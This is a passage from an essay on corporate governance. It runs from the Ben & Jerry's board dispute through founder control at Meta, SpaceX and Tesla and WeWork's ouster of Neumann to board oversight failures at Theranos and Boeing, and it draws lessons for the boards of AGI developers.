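Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands that December as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, with ter Kulve as chief executive, and kept a stake of just under 20%. Within days Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws. A new nine-year term limit, which counted years already served, disqualified Mittal and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January 2026, six of the eight directors had left, and the two who remained had links to the parent company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

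The merger agreement required directors to follow Unilever's code of conduct, so Magnum had some basis for asking them to sign its own. But the agreement contains no term limit, and it bars the owner from removing independent directors on its own initiative. The former directors argue that disqualifying people already in office amounts to removing them.

On 21 August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (Inklebarger, 2026) reported that he acknowledged a tension between the agreement's grant of authority to the board and its limits on the directors' power to sue. But he held that the directors could not sue on the company's behalf. Fried and Reiter note that the agreement entitles Ben & Jerry's itself to an injunction if Unilever breaks it. However, Magnum, which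 owns Ben & Jerry's, successfully asked the court to drop the company from the case, according to Just Food. The former directors had warned that this reading would leave their rights to "Unilever’s self-policing". They can still sue over missed payments and challenge the new eligibility rules, so they may yet win on the term limit.

Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the Foundation entirely. Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments provided the governance that the merger agreement requires (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). Under the agreement, sitting Class I directors choose new ones, and it is unclear who should choose when none are left. The new directors have experience in areas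 including civil rights and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*), but their independence will be easier to judge once they disagree with Magnum about something they want to publish.

The dispute has also become personal. Mittal sued Unilever for defamation in March. In September Magnum accused her of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" behaviour, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

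### Fried and Reiter's argument

Fried and Reiter use Ben & Jerry's to warn investors about mission guardians in AI companies. Their argument runs as follows.

1. Mission guardians decide how much profit investors give up, but they answer to nobody, because they choose their own successors and the investors cannot dismiss them.
2. No company can pay guardians for results, because benefit to society is too open-ended to measure in the way profit can be.
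3. Guardians may therefore do too little, as most critics expect, by giving in to investors, founders and staff who own shares. But they may also do too much, and so harm investors and set back their own mission.
4. Guardians did too much at both of the companies where investors had no way to remove them: Ben & Jerry's, and OpenAI when it dismissed Altman.
5. Investors should therefore be wary of such companies unless they have a "kill switch", such as the power Fried and Reiter describe to end Anthropic's trust.

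Fried and Reiter concede that a kill switch would make guardians less able to protect the public. They also say they do not know whether society is better off with OpenAI's guardians. Fried discloses serving as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

The fourth step is the weakest. It rests on two failures out of two, but Ben & Jerry's board had worked for about 20 years before it failed, and Anthropic's has not faced a comparable fight. It also lacks a comparison with how often ordinary boards damage their companies. The two boards that failed had very different powers, since OpenAI's directors controlled the whole business, while those at Ben & Jerry's could not hire a manager or set a budget. But both boards challenged the people who ran the company without having managers who would carry out their decision. That might explain the two defeats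 just as well as the directors' freedom from investors does.

### Did the boycott cost Unilever billions?

Fried and Reiter write that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value within a very short period around the boycott announcement, roughly 30 times what it had paid for Ben & Jerry's. They acknowledge that Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time. The article they cite for the fall appeared three days after the announcement, and its headline attributed the fall to rising commodity prices.

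The pension funds' sales were probably too small to explain much of the loss directly, though they could have frightened other investors. New York's $111 million was less than 0.1% of Unilever's value of about $150 billion, and six holdings of that size would have been less than 0.5%. Jope also had other troubles, including a failed attempt to buy the consumer business of the drug company GSK.

A better estimate would compare Unilever's shares with those of similar companies when Ben & Jerry's announced the boycott and again when Unilever ended it in June 2022. If the boycott had cost billions, much of that value should have returned when it ended. The lawsuits, investigations and lost management time were real costs either way, but there is little evidence that they came close to $10 billion.

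### Did the directors defeat their own mission?

The evidence here is stronger. Zinger had needed Ben & Jerry's consent to renew his licence, but after the fight he no longer did, so the directors lost the chance to stop him later. If they had kept quiet, though, he would probably have gone on selling the ice cream, as he had for three decades.

Fried and Reiter also argue that taking a stand on Israel was outside the company's historical mission, which they describe as sustainability, charity and opposition to growth hormones and genetically modified ingredients. If they are right, the directors failed at a project of their own rather than defeating the mission they were appointed to protect. Fried and Reiter avoid this problem by judging the directors against the mission as the directors saw it. Their account of the mission is also rather narrow. The company's articles refer to injustice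 in "international communities", and the former directors say Ben & Jerry's campaigned on the Gulf War before Unilever bought it.

What happened to the board and the Foundation may support their case better than the sales in Israel do. The former directors say Unilever gave the Foundation more than $68 million over 24 years. In July 2026 the Foundation said that funding cuts had put its operations at risk, though Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding the Foundation (Harvey (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). If the fight over Israel led to those cuts and to the directors losing their seats, it damaged parts of the mission that had nothing to do with Israel.

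### Too strong or too weak?

One can also read the episode as showing that the board was too weak. Van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, argues that the sale to Unilever in 2000 determined the company's future, because the power to sell and vote shares ultimately shapes what a company becomes. Van den Hoek also found the board's composition "surprisingly resilient", but published that before Magnum emptied the board by changing the bylaws. Events since then support the argument about shareholder power and count heavily against the finding of resilience.

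Some facts do suggest that the board had too much power. The directors publicly committed Ben & Jerry's to a policy that Unilever opposed, and Unilever had to give up part of the business to escape it. They then stayed in office for more than three years and won a settlement worth millions of dollars for causes they favoured.

Most of what followed the announcement suggests that the board had little power over Unilever. Unilever's chief executive for the brand rewrote the statement, and Unilever then transferred the Israeli business without the directors' consent. The directors' trademark veto covered actions by the chief executive, so it may not have been much use against a deal that Unilever made itself. Unilever's stockholders later sued because it had not told them about the board's 2020 decision. A judge ruled that Unilever did not have to tell them, since it kept operational control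 over whether a boycott happened (The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry’s Israel boycott*).

The fight began because the directors could announce a decision that angered governments on two continents, and it ended as it did because they could not make the company act on it. A board with less control would probably never have made the announcement, though more control might have let it carry out the decision.

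### Who should be able to remove the guardians?

Fried and Reiter make a good case that guardians should answer to someone, but it need not be the investors. Unilever had no kill switch and still got its way on Israel within a year, and OpenAI's investors needed only five days. Fried and Reiter reply that the legality of Magnum's term limit is still in dispute, and that the directors did a lot of damage before anyone removed them. A kill switch might have spared Unilever much of that damage. But in a company whose products could harm outsiders, investors would be most tempted to use it when the guardians were giving up a lot of profit to prevent that harm. A court with the power to remove directors who strayed from their mission would be slower, but it would have no financial stake in the decision.

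What happened with Zinger could also happen at a single AGI developer. An owner who disliked the board's refusal to release a model could transfer the model to another company and let that company release it. To prevent this, the board would need a veto over the owner's actions as well as the chief executive's. It would also need its own right to sue, and bylaws that the owner could not rewrite alone.

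## Founders who cannot be outvoted: Meta, Tesla and WeWork

Unilever and Magnum could override the directors of Ben & Jerry's because they owned the company. At many technology companies, the chief executive has that power, even though the directors are meant to supervise the chief executive. Founders usually get it from dual-class shares, meaning two or more classes of stock with unequal votes. The founder keeps the shares with the most votes and sells the rest to investors, who cannot outvote the founder.

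Only about 10% of the companies that went public in the United States between 1980 and 2024 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg reports. In 2025, 41% did, including 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed.

### How 9% of the shares can outvote the other 91%

Suppose a company has 1,000 shares, and the founder's shares carry ten votes each while everyone else's carry one. A founder with 91 shares has 910 votes, and the other shareholders have 909 in total. The founder therefore wins every vote with 9.1% of the equity, and bears only 9.1% of the loss if the company's value falls.

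More generally, a founder who owns a fraction *e* of the equity, all in shares with *k* votes each, has *ke* / (*ke* + 1 − *e*) of the votes if all other shares have one vote each. This is a majority when *e* is greater than 1 / (*k* + 1).

| Votes per founder's share | Equity needed for a majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | Just over 50% |
| 3 | Just over 25% |
| 10 | About 9.1% |
| 20 | About 4.8% |

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, owns about 13% of the company, nearly all of it in ten-vote shares, which gives him roughly 60% of the votes. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a stockholder proposal published by the investor network PRI, puts the figure at more than 61%. He could sell about 30% of his shares and still have a majority of the votes.

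At Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, a proposal asking the board to phase out the unequal votes, perhaps within seven years, got 26.5% of the vote, according to *Meta AGM Results*. But Zuckerberg cast about 3.4 billion of the roughly 5.2 billion votes, and more than three-quarters of the rest were in favour. Outside investors objected less to the directors. Peggy Alford, who chairs the committee that handles pay and nominations, would have won without Zuckerberg's votes, though with only 56.3%.

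Meta's directors can in principle dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could then vote them out and have their successors reappoint him. The directors therefore have little reason to dismiss him unless they think he would accept the decision.

### SpaceX removes the board's power to dismiss

Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, has gone further. It has also been an AI developer since it took over Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026. It went public that June and raised about $85.7 billion, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026).

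The public bought SpaceX's Class A shares, which have one vote each. Musk holds most of the Class B shares, which have ten votes each. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed shortly before the sale, estimated that he would have 82.4% of the votes. Class B holders alone elect 51% of the directors, and only they can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. In a letter reported by Fortune (2026), the leaders of several investment funds complained that "as a mathematical matter" Musk could lose his job only by voting against himself. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, called the removal provision "not common", because boards normally keep the formal power to dismiss the chief executive (Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*).

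Musk owned nearly half of SpaceX's equity at the listing, so he would have had great influence even with ordinary shares. The special Class B shares matter more if he sells, because their holders keep the right to elect most of the directors as long as one such share exists. Musk could sell almost everything he owns and still choose most of the board, provided he kept more than half of the remaining Class B shares.

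The charter also lets Musk run businesses that compete with SpaceX, and he has no duty to bring it new opportunities. If SpaceX's directors refused to pursue a dangerous line of AI research, he could do so at another of his companies, and competing with SpaceX in this way would not breach a duty to it.

### Tesla: control with a fifth of the votes

Musk runs Tesla but has no special shares in it. He owned about 22% of the company in January 2018, when the board approved the largest pay award any public company had ever given. He could earn options to buy 12 blocks of shares, each equal to 1% of the company, as Tesla met targets for its market value and its operations. Tesla had met them all by early 2023, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's 2018 Pay Package* (Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, 2025).

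Richard Tornetta, a stockholder with nine shares, sued. In January 2024 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's trial court for company disputes, found that Musk had controlled Tesla, at least for the purpose of this award. Musk therefore had to prove that the award, initially valued at around $56 billion, was entirely fair to the company. He failed, and McCormick ordered Tesla to cancel the award (O'Connell, 2025, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk’s Tesla Compensation Package*).

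McCormick's findings show how Musk could control Tesla's board with a fifth of the votes. Ira Ehrenpreis, who chaired the pay committee, had known Musk for about 15 years. Antonio Gracias, another member, had done business with him for even longer and went on holiday with his family. Robyn Denholm, also a member, had made most of her fortune from her pay as a Tesla director. Todd Maron, the company's chief lawyer and a main go-between in the talks over Musk's pay, had been Musk's divorce lawyer. The committee hardly bargained, and Musk largely set the terms and the timetable. The directors never seriously asked whether Tesla needed to offer so much to keep a chief executive who already had a large stake in its success.

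Stockholders other than Musk and his brother had approved the award in 2018 by about 73%. McCormick gave that vote little weight because Tesla had told them that directors with close ties to Musk were independent. In June 2024, after she had published her findings, Tesla asked them again, and about 72% approved. McCormick ruled that a vote after the trial could not make the award valid.

The Delaware Supreme Court restored the award on 19 December 2025. It held that cancelling it was the wrong remedy because that would have left Musk unpaid for six years of work, and it gave Tornetta $1 in damages. The judges did not decide whether the award was fair or whether the second vote had cured its faults (Gibson Dunn, *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025)). They also left open many of the questions McCormick had raised about control and the directors' independence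 (Bell, Kristy and Grasso, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission*). Her account of the board is therefore the only judicial finding on the subject, but no higher court has endorsed it.

The second vote, in 2024, is a serious objection to the idea that Musk took advantage of Tesla's owners. They had a long and unflattering account of how the directors had behaved, and nearly three-quarters of them still voted to pay him. But their choice was different from the board's in 2018, because Musk had already done the work and many stockholders feared he would leave or lose interest if they voted no. Their approval also does not show that the directors were independent. A weak board may do little harm to stockholders who agree with the chief executive, but it would not protect outsiders well if they had no vote.

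Early in 2024, Musk wrote on X that he wanted about 25% of Tesla's votes before making it a leader in AI and robotics, and would otherwise prefer to build products elsewhere. *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026) quotes him describing that share as "[e]nough to be influential, but not so much that I can’t be overturned". He already had another AI company, so the directors could not dismiss this as an empty threat.

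Tesla's directors gave Musk much of what he wanted. In August 2025 they granted him an interim award worth about $29 billion, intended as a substitute if he lost the 2018 award for good. In November stockholders approved another award, worth up to $1 trillion if Tesla meets its targets, which could raise his stake from 13% to about 25%. An AGI developer's board could face the same pressure from a chief scientist with no special shares, if the directors believed the work would stop without that person.

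### The move to Texas and Delaware's reply

As O'Kane (2025) reported in *Elon Musk’s $56B Tesla pay package restored by Delaware Supreme Court*, Tesla's stockholders also voted in June 2024 to move its legal home from Delaware to Texas, and other companies followed. In 2025 Texas allowed listed companies to set a minimum shareholding of up to 3% for anyone suing on the company's behalf. Tesla adopted the full 3% within days, a threshold Tornetta would not have met with his nine shares. SpaceX later adopted the same minimum, which was worth about $53 billion at its offering price.

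SpaceX's rules also bar stockholders from suing as a group and require them to give up jury trials. Texas law presumes that directors acted in good faith and were properly informed. To win, a stockholder must rebut that presumption and show fraud, deliberate misconduct, a knowing breach of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. A federal court has upheld a similar ownership threshold at another Texas company, but SpaceX warned that some of its other restrictions are untested.

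Delaware's legislature responded in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which changed the rules for deals between a company and its controller. Under the old case law, such a deal generally had to pass the entire fairness test unless both an independent committee and the other stockholders had approved it.

- Either approval is now enough for most deals. A controller who wants to buy out the other stockholders still needs both.
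- Someone with less than a majority of the votes counts as a controller only if they can elect most of the directors, or if they have at least a third of the votes and enough power over management to match a majority owner.
- If a listed company's board has found that a director is independent under stock exchange rules, courts must presume that the director has no conflict, and a stockholder needs strong and specific facts to overcome this.
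- Stockholders who want to inspect company records before suing can usually get only formal documents such as minutes, and not directors' emails.

With 22% of the votes, Musk would probably not have counted as Tesla's controller under this law. Tornetta would then have had to overcome a presumption that the directors were independent, with fewer documents to draw on.

Opponents argued that SB 21 broke with Delaware tradition and violated the state's constitution (Neff, Gerber and colleagues, in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments*). Thomas Rutledge, a stockholder in the power company Clearway Energy, challenged the law in a suit over the company's purchase of $117 million of assets from its controlling stockholder. He said the law took away the Court of Chancery's power to do justice and wiped out claims that stockholders already had. The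 Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments on 27 February 2026. SB 21 therefore covers past deals as well as new ones, except where a case was already pending or finished by 17 February 2025 (Mondaq).

The law firm Skadden (2026) advises companies to have an informed committee of disinterested directors, or the other stockholders, approve any deal with a controller. A controller who hides important facts from the committee could still lose the law's protection. But stockholder suits over such deals concern controllers who enrich themselves at the company's expense, so even under the old law, a stockholder could not have used one to stop a founder from risking public safety.

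Musk has not returned to Delaware despite its more lenient rules, and he now wants to combine his two largest companies, Tesla and SpaceX. At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December 2026, Denholm, who chairs the board and leads its committee on the merger, said that the talks had progressed but had not produced an agreement. According to 凤凰网's *特斯拉与SpaceX合并谈判仍在推进，董事长称尚未达成协议* (2026), owners of more than half of Tesla's shares would have to approve. Musk owns nearly a fifth, so if his own shares count, he needs just under two-fifths of the others. He has stepped back from the talks, but SpaceX says a deal still needs his approval. If the merged company kept SpaceX's voting rules, Tesla's stockholders would lose their ability to outvote Musk.

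### Does founder control pay?

Founders have a reasonable case for this much protection. A fund manager can sell a stock in seconds, and an activist investor can campaign to replace managers whose projects lose money for years. Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, point to Warren Buffett at Berkshire Hathaway and to Alphabet's founders, who used their extra votes to protect investments that took a decade to pay off. They also argue that critics misread Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, whose 1932 book founded the modern study of corporate control. Berle and Means feared hired managers who owned no stock and answered to millions of scattered stockholders. That problem doesn't arise when a founder has a large stake and most of the votes.

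That solves one problem but leaves another, because the controlling stockholder at Meta and SpaceX also runs the company. Meta's division for virtual reality and smart glasses lost more than $75 billion between 2020 and 2025, and Zuckerberg could keep funding it whatever other investors thought. His voting control will have saved Meta from the costly mistake of abandoning these products if they become as important as he expects, but if they don't, it will have been the reason the losses went on for so long.

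Bebchuk and his fellow law professor Kobi Kastiel have made the fullest case against permanent founder control. In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), they argue that a founder's special skills fade as markets change, while the founder's stake usually shrinks, so the arrangement tends to do more harm and less good over time. The founder still has reason to keep control because it brings private advantages. Suppose a founder with 10% of the equity wants a project that will cost the company $100 million but bring the founder $20 million in prestige or business for another venture. The founder's share of the loss is only $10 million, so the founder comes out $10 million ahead while the other shareholders lose $90 million. In *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019), Bebchuk and Kastiel found that in most of the dual-class companies they examined, the controller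 could fall below 10% of the equity without losing control.

Studies of company value broadly fit their argument about time. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, compared dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. Investors valued the dual-class companies more highly when they listed, but the advantage disappeared within about six to nine years. Robert Jackson, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, compared companies where founders' extra votes were permanent with those where they would expire. Seven or more years after listing, the companies with permanent extra votes traded at a significant discount to the others.

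Ritter's figures on returns look much better for founders. Lichtenberg reports that technology companies that have listed with unequal votes since 1980 did about 19 percentage points better than similar stocks in the three years after listing, while those with a single class of stock did 2.4 points worse. These results do not conflict with the other studies, because three years is well within the period when those studies also find an advantage. It is hard to tell how much of that advantage the extra votes caused, because investors are most willing to accept weak rights from a founder whose company they badly want to own. The best companies may therefore be the ones that are able to list with unequal votes. A cleaner test would follow companies whose founders lost their extra votes on a date fixed years earlier, before anyone knew how well the companies would be doing.

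On balance, the evidence favours giving founders extra votes for a limited period, as the proposal to Meta's board would do, but that evidence measures benefits to stockholders. For an AGI developer, the relevant benefit is that a founder could delay a dangerous model despite investors' complaints, which is part of the case for the founders' share at Anthropic. The same votes would protect a founder who wanted to release the model over the directors' objections. With a seven-year limit, the founder might also still have the extra votes when the most dangerous decisions were made. Ending them when the company's models reach a specified level of ability might be better, though someone independent of the founder would have to judge when the models had reached it.

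### How Adam Neumann lost WeWork

Founders with a majority of the votes sometimes leave against their will. Adam Neumann co-founded WeWork, which took long leases on office buildings and rented out the space for short periods. In January 2019 its largest backer, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, invested at a valuation of $47 billion. WeWork had lost $1.9 billion in 2018 on revenue of $1.8 billion.

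When WeWork filed to go public in August 2019, Neumann's shares had 20 votes each, and he could have replaced the whole board. If he died or became disabled, his wife would help choose his successor. The directors had tolerated much from him, including leases on buildings he partly owned and a $5.9 million payment for rights to the word "We". He later returned the money.

Public investors balked at all this and at the losses. Neumann cut his votes to ten per share and dropped his wife's role, but WeWork still could not find enough buyers, even at a small fraction of the January price. The company would run out of cash within months without new money, and banks had promised to lend it $6 billion only if the share sale raised at least $3 billion. SoftBank and several directors pressed Neumann to go, and according to press reports he voted for his own removal. On 24 September he resigned as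 chief executive and agreed to reduce his votes to three per share, which ended his majority.

Neumann remained chairman until October, when WeWork chose a rescue offer from SoftBank over one from JPMorgan. The deal valued the company at about $8 billion. SoftBank agreed to lend $5 billion, to pay early $1.5 billion it had already promised to invest, and to offer existing stockholders up to $3 billion for their shares. Neumann gave up the chair, and the board gained the right to vote his remaining shares. In return, he could sell up to $970 million of stock to SoftBank and would get a $185 million consulting fee and about $500 million in credit to repay his bank loans. SoftBank withdrew its offer for the shares in 2020. After a lawsuit, it bought about half as much stock from Neumann as it had first agreed to.

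Neumann left more because WeWork was running out of money than because of its board. Mostly the same directors had let him do as he liked while investors were eager, and he could have used his votes to dismiss them in September as easily as in January. But by September WeWork faced bankruptcy, which would have made his shares and votes worthless. The directors helped by giving SoftBank someone to work with and by comparing the two rescue offers, but they could not have made him leave if WeWork had been profitable.

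Something similar had happened at Uber in 2017. Its founder, Travis Kalanick, and his allies held most of the votes, but after a string of scandals five large investors demanded that he resign as chief executive, and he did so in June. He kept his seat on the board. Uber's investors had less power over Kalanick than SoftBank had over Neumann, because Uber was not about to run out of cash. But the company was losing billions and would need their goodwill to raise more.

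Nobody has this kind of power over Zuckerberg, because Meta's advertising profits can pay for most of what he wants. A single AGI developer might start out more like WeWork, spending huge sums on computers before it earned much, and end up more like Meta. Its funders would then have the most power over the founder before AGI arrived and the least afterwards, when the board was most likely to need their help. In the early years, they could insist on directors whom the founder could not remove. But SoftBank and Uber's investors acted to save their investments, and funders who expected to make a fortune from a reckless founder would have little reason to insist on such directors.

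## Boards that were not told: Theranos and Boeing

WeWork's directors knew about many of Adam Neumann's excesses and tolerated them. Other boards have let dangerous practices continue because they did not know about them, or knew only what managers chose to tell them. OpenAI's directors had a similar complaint in 2023, because they had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. A board can have every legal power it needs and still fail to act because nobody has told the directors that there is anything to decide.

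### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 to run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. By 2013, when it began selling tests to the public, its directors included two former US secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger. Fortune (2016) noted critics' complaints that the board lacked medical experience. Holmes was chair and chief executive, and held almost all the votes.

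James Mattis, a Marine general, joined the board in July 2013, soon after he retired from the military. He testified at Holmes's criminal trial in 2021 that he had asked for a test of Theranos's devices alongside the equipment the military already used. This was the right evidence to ask for, but according to KEYT's *Former Defense Secretary James Mattis invested $85,000 in Theranos*, the test had not taken place by the time he joined. He had also asked why Holmes wanted him, since he was "not a medical person", and was told that he could help build elite teams.

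That year Mattis visited Theranos's headquarters and saw its own analyser. He did not see the commercial machines that, according to two former employees, ran most of the tests (MassDevice's *Former defense chief James Mattis testifies in Elizabeth Holmes federal fraud trial*). He told jurors that Holmes was in charge at board meetings and that he had "no other source of information" about the devices, Good Morning America reported.

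Theranos employees knew much more than the board. Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory director, testified that he had warned Holmes before the 2013 launch that the device was not ready, according to Dark Daily. A director with no scientific training could have asked Rosendorff whether the device was ready and understood his answer.

But George Shultz heard from an employee and still believed Holmes. His grandson Tyler, who worked at Theranos, told him in 2014 that its tests were unreliable. Nobody working for the board could find out whether the junior employee in his family or the celebrated founder was right.

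People outside the board exposed the problems at Theranos. Tyler Shultz and Rosendorff helped John Carreyrou, a Wall Street Journal reporter, who published his first article on the company in October 2015. Another former employee, Erika Cheung, complained to the federal agency that oversees laboratories. Its inspectors found that one Theranos laboratory was putting patients in immediate danger, and in 2016 the agency revoked that laboratory's certificate. Dark Daily reported that Mattis and other directors were surprised to learn in 2015 that Theranos was using competitors' machines. "I couldn’t see why we were being surprised on such fundamental issues," Mattis told the jury, which later convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

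Mattis was in no position to evaluate the technology, as Holmes's lawyer got him to agree (Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Defense Chief Trusted Holmes, Says He Was Misled on Theranos*), but the comparison he had wanted would not have required much expertise from him. Someone could have drawn two samples from each of 200 volunteers, sent one to Theranos and the other to an ordinary laboratory, and compared the results. The Hill's *Former Defense Secretary Mattis testifies in Theranos CEO trial* reports that Theranos paid Mattis $150,000 a year, which could have paid a laboratory scientist to do this for the directors.

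Holmes could have used her votes to replace directors who confronted her with bad results. They could still have resigned and said why, and their reputations were much of what they had brought to the company.

### What the law expects directors to find out

Directors' duty of oversight is part of their duty of loyalty. Its modern form comes from a 1996 Delaware ruling about Caremark, a health-care company, and lawyers call suits alleging a breach of it Caremark claims. Directors act in bad faith if they set up no system at all for bringing problems to their attention, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it.

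For more than two decades the duty seldom caused directors much trouble. Then, in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Chief Justice Strine applied it for the Delaware Supreme Court to Blue Bell, a Texas ice-cream maker. Blue Bell's products had infected customers with listeria, and three people died in 2015.

The court had to accept the stockholder's well-supported allegations at that stage. According to those allegations, inspectors had been finding faults at Blue Bell's plants since 2009, and ten tests for listeria came back positive in 2014. Managers knew, but listeria does not appear in the minutes of that year's board meetings. The directors heard that an outside sanitation audit "went well". On 19 February 2015, six days after Texas officials told the company they had found listeria in its products, the board met but did not discuss the finding. Blue Bell began its first recall four days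 later.

The directors replied that Blue Bell had safety manuals, that government inspectors visited regularly, and that managers briefed the board on operations. Strine held that none of this amounted to a system for the board to monitor food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that made little except ice cream. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The law requires directors to try to set up such a system but leaves its design largely to them.

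### The 737 MAX

Boeing had no dominant founder, and most of its directors were independent of management. On 29 October 2018 one of its new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157, and regulators around the world grounded the model. In both crashes, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

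Stockholders sued the directors on Boeing's behalf. On 7 September 2021 Morgan Zurn, a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, allowed the claim to proceed, relying heavily on *Marchand*. The stockholders alleged that the board had no committee charged with aircraft safety, did not regularly put safety on its agenda, and had no established way for employees' warnings to reach it. They also alleged that after the first crash, the directors largely accepted the managers' assurances that the aircraft was safe and did not investigate for themselves while it kept flying.

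In their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors objected that the judge had seen only part of the record. The two sides settled for $237.5 million in November 2021, so no trial tested that objection. The pension funds that led the suit expected the settlement to be a record for a Delaware case of its kind, according to the Fire & Police Pension Association of Colorado's *Statements on Proposed Settlement of Boeing Lawsuit* (2021). The directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing, as Fox 13 Seattle's *Judge approves $237.5M Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max* explains, and the victims' families received nothing from this suit.

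The reforms may have mattered more than the money. Boeing agreed to have at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to keep the roles of chair and chief executive separate. Its chief safety officer would have to report to a board committee on aerospace safety. An ombudsperson would hear employees' concerns for five years but would report to the chief safety officer (Lieff Cabraser), so a warning about that officer's decisions would go first to that officer.

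### A well-informed board and four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of the side of a 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet over Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries, and the aircraft landed safely. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug to reach some faulty rivets and had not put back the four bolts that held it in place. They did not record removing the bolts, and nobody inspected the work.

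Stockholders sued again, but Boeing's board had changed by then. The safety committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and safety came up at every full board meeting. On 13 August 2026 the same judge dismissed the case in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026). The stockholders had listed warnings from reports to the directors over 95 pages. Zurn found at most "yellow flags", either because managers were already working on the problems or because the problems had nothing to do with the door plug. Treating every report as a warning that the board ignored would punish directors for collecting information.

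The ruling was probably right about the directors' good faith, but it is less reassuring about safety. After the blowout, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aircraft makers, took less than two months to identify 97 alleged violations of its rules. The directors had been receiving reports on many of the same kinds of problem for years. In 2023 they learned that the number of workers wrongly certifying steps as complete had stayed "steady" since 2021, despite new training and monitoring.

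The directors also received annual reports saying that the FAA had sent Boeing letters of investigation and notices of corrective action. The stockholders could not show that the board knew what these were about. They suspected the subject was missing records of removed parts, because Boeing's later plea agreement with prosecutors said the FAA had raised the company's policy on removals many times since 2019. Zurn declined to infer that the directors knew this. An engineer working for the board could have asked to read the letters. If the stockholders were right, the letters concerned the same weakness that let the aircraft leave the factory without its bolts.

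### Why these claims usually fail

*Caremark* called a claim that directors failed to oversee their company "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. The stockholder has to prove that directors knew they were neglecting their duty, and even gross negligence is not enough. The stockholder must also generally first give specific facts showing that too many directors are compromised for the board to decide fairly whether to sue. In a related claim against two Blue Bell executives, the stockholder needed eight such directors and the lower court counted seven. The Delaware Supreme Court counted an eighth, a former finance chief who owed his career to the chief executive's family.

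Courts also treat business risks differently from breaches of the law. Zurn regarded Boeing's production targets as a business decision, and according to a 2022 ruling, no Delaware court had yet held directors liable solely for failing to monitor business risk. Blue Bell and Boeing both worked under detailed safety rules, whereas a dangerous AI experiment might break no law. An AGI developer's charter would therefore need to require the board to find out about dangers, whether or not they were illegal.

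Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, advise directors to review their monitoring and reporting. Boeing's lawyers, Nelles, Traps and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, point out that detailed records of an engaged board help to defeat oversight suits. This gives directors more reason to ask for reports than to check whether they are useful.

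### What a board would need

A board that cannot judge a technology unaided needs its own experts, hired by the directors. OpenAI's safety committee has no known full-time staff for overseeing the company. At Theranos, one or two experts might have been enough. But experts can be misled too. The FAA had plenty of engineers, yet Boeing misled the agency about the 737 MAX and settled a criminal charge over it in 2021. The board's staff would therefore need to see original test results and repeat important tests themselves, instead of reading a summary prepared for them.

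This matters more for a single AGI developer than it did for Theranos. Outsiders could expose Theranos because any ordinary laboratory could check its blood tests. With a single AGI developer, outsiders might have no access to a comparable model or to the computers needed to test one.

Employees also need a way to reach the directors without going through their managers. Since 2002, American law has required the audit committee of a listed company to provide a confidential channel for complaints about accounting, but there is no general equivalent for safety. Counting complaints is a poor substitute for talking to employees. In December 2023, Boeing's directors learned that employees had filed fewer safety reports than the year before, which could have meant fewer problems or more fear of retaliation. Someone also has to check what employees say. At Theranos, George Shultz dismissed a true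 warning, and OpenAI's directors acted on a memo whose author had not checked several of its stories.

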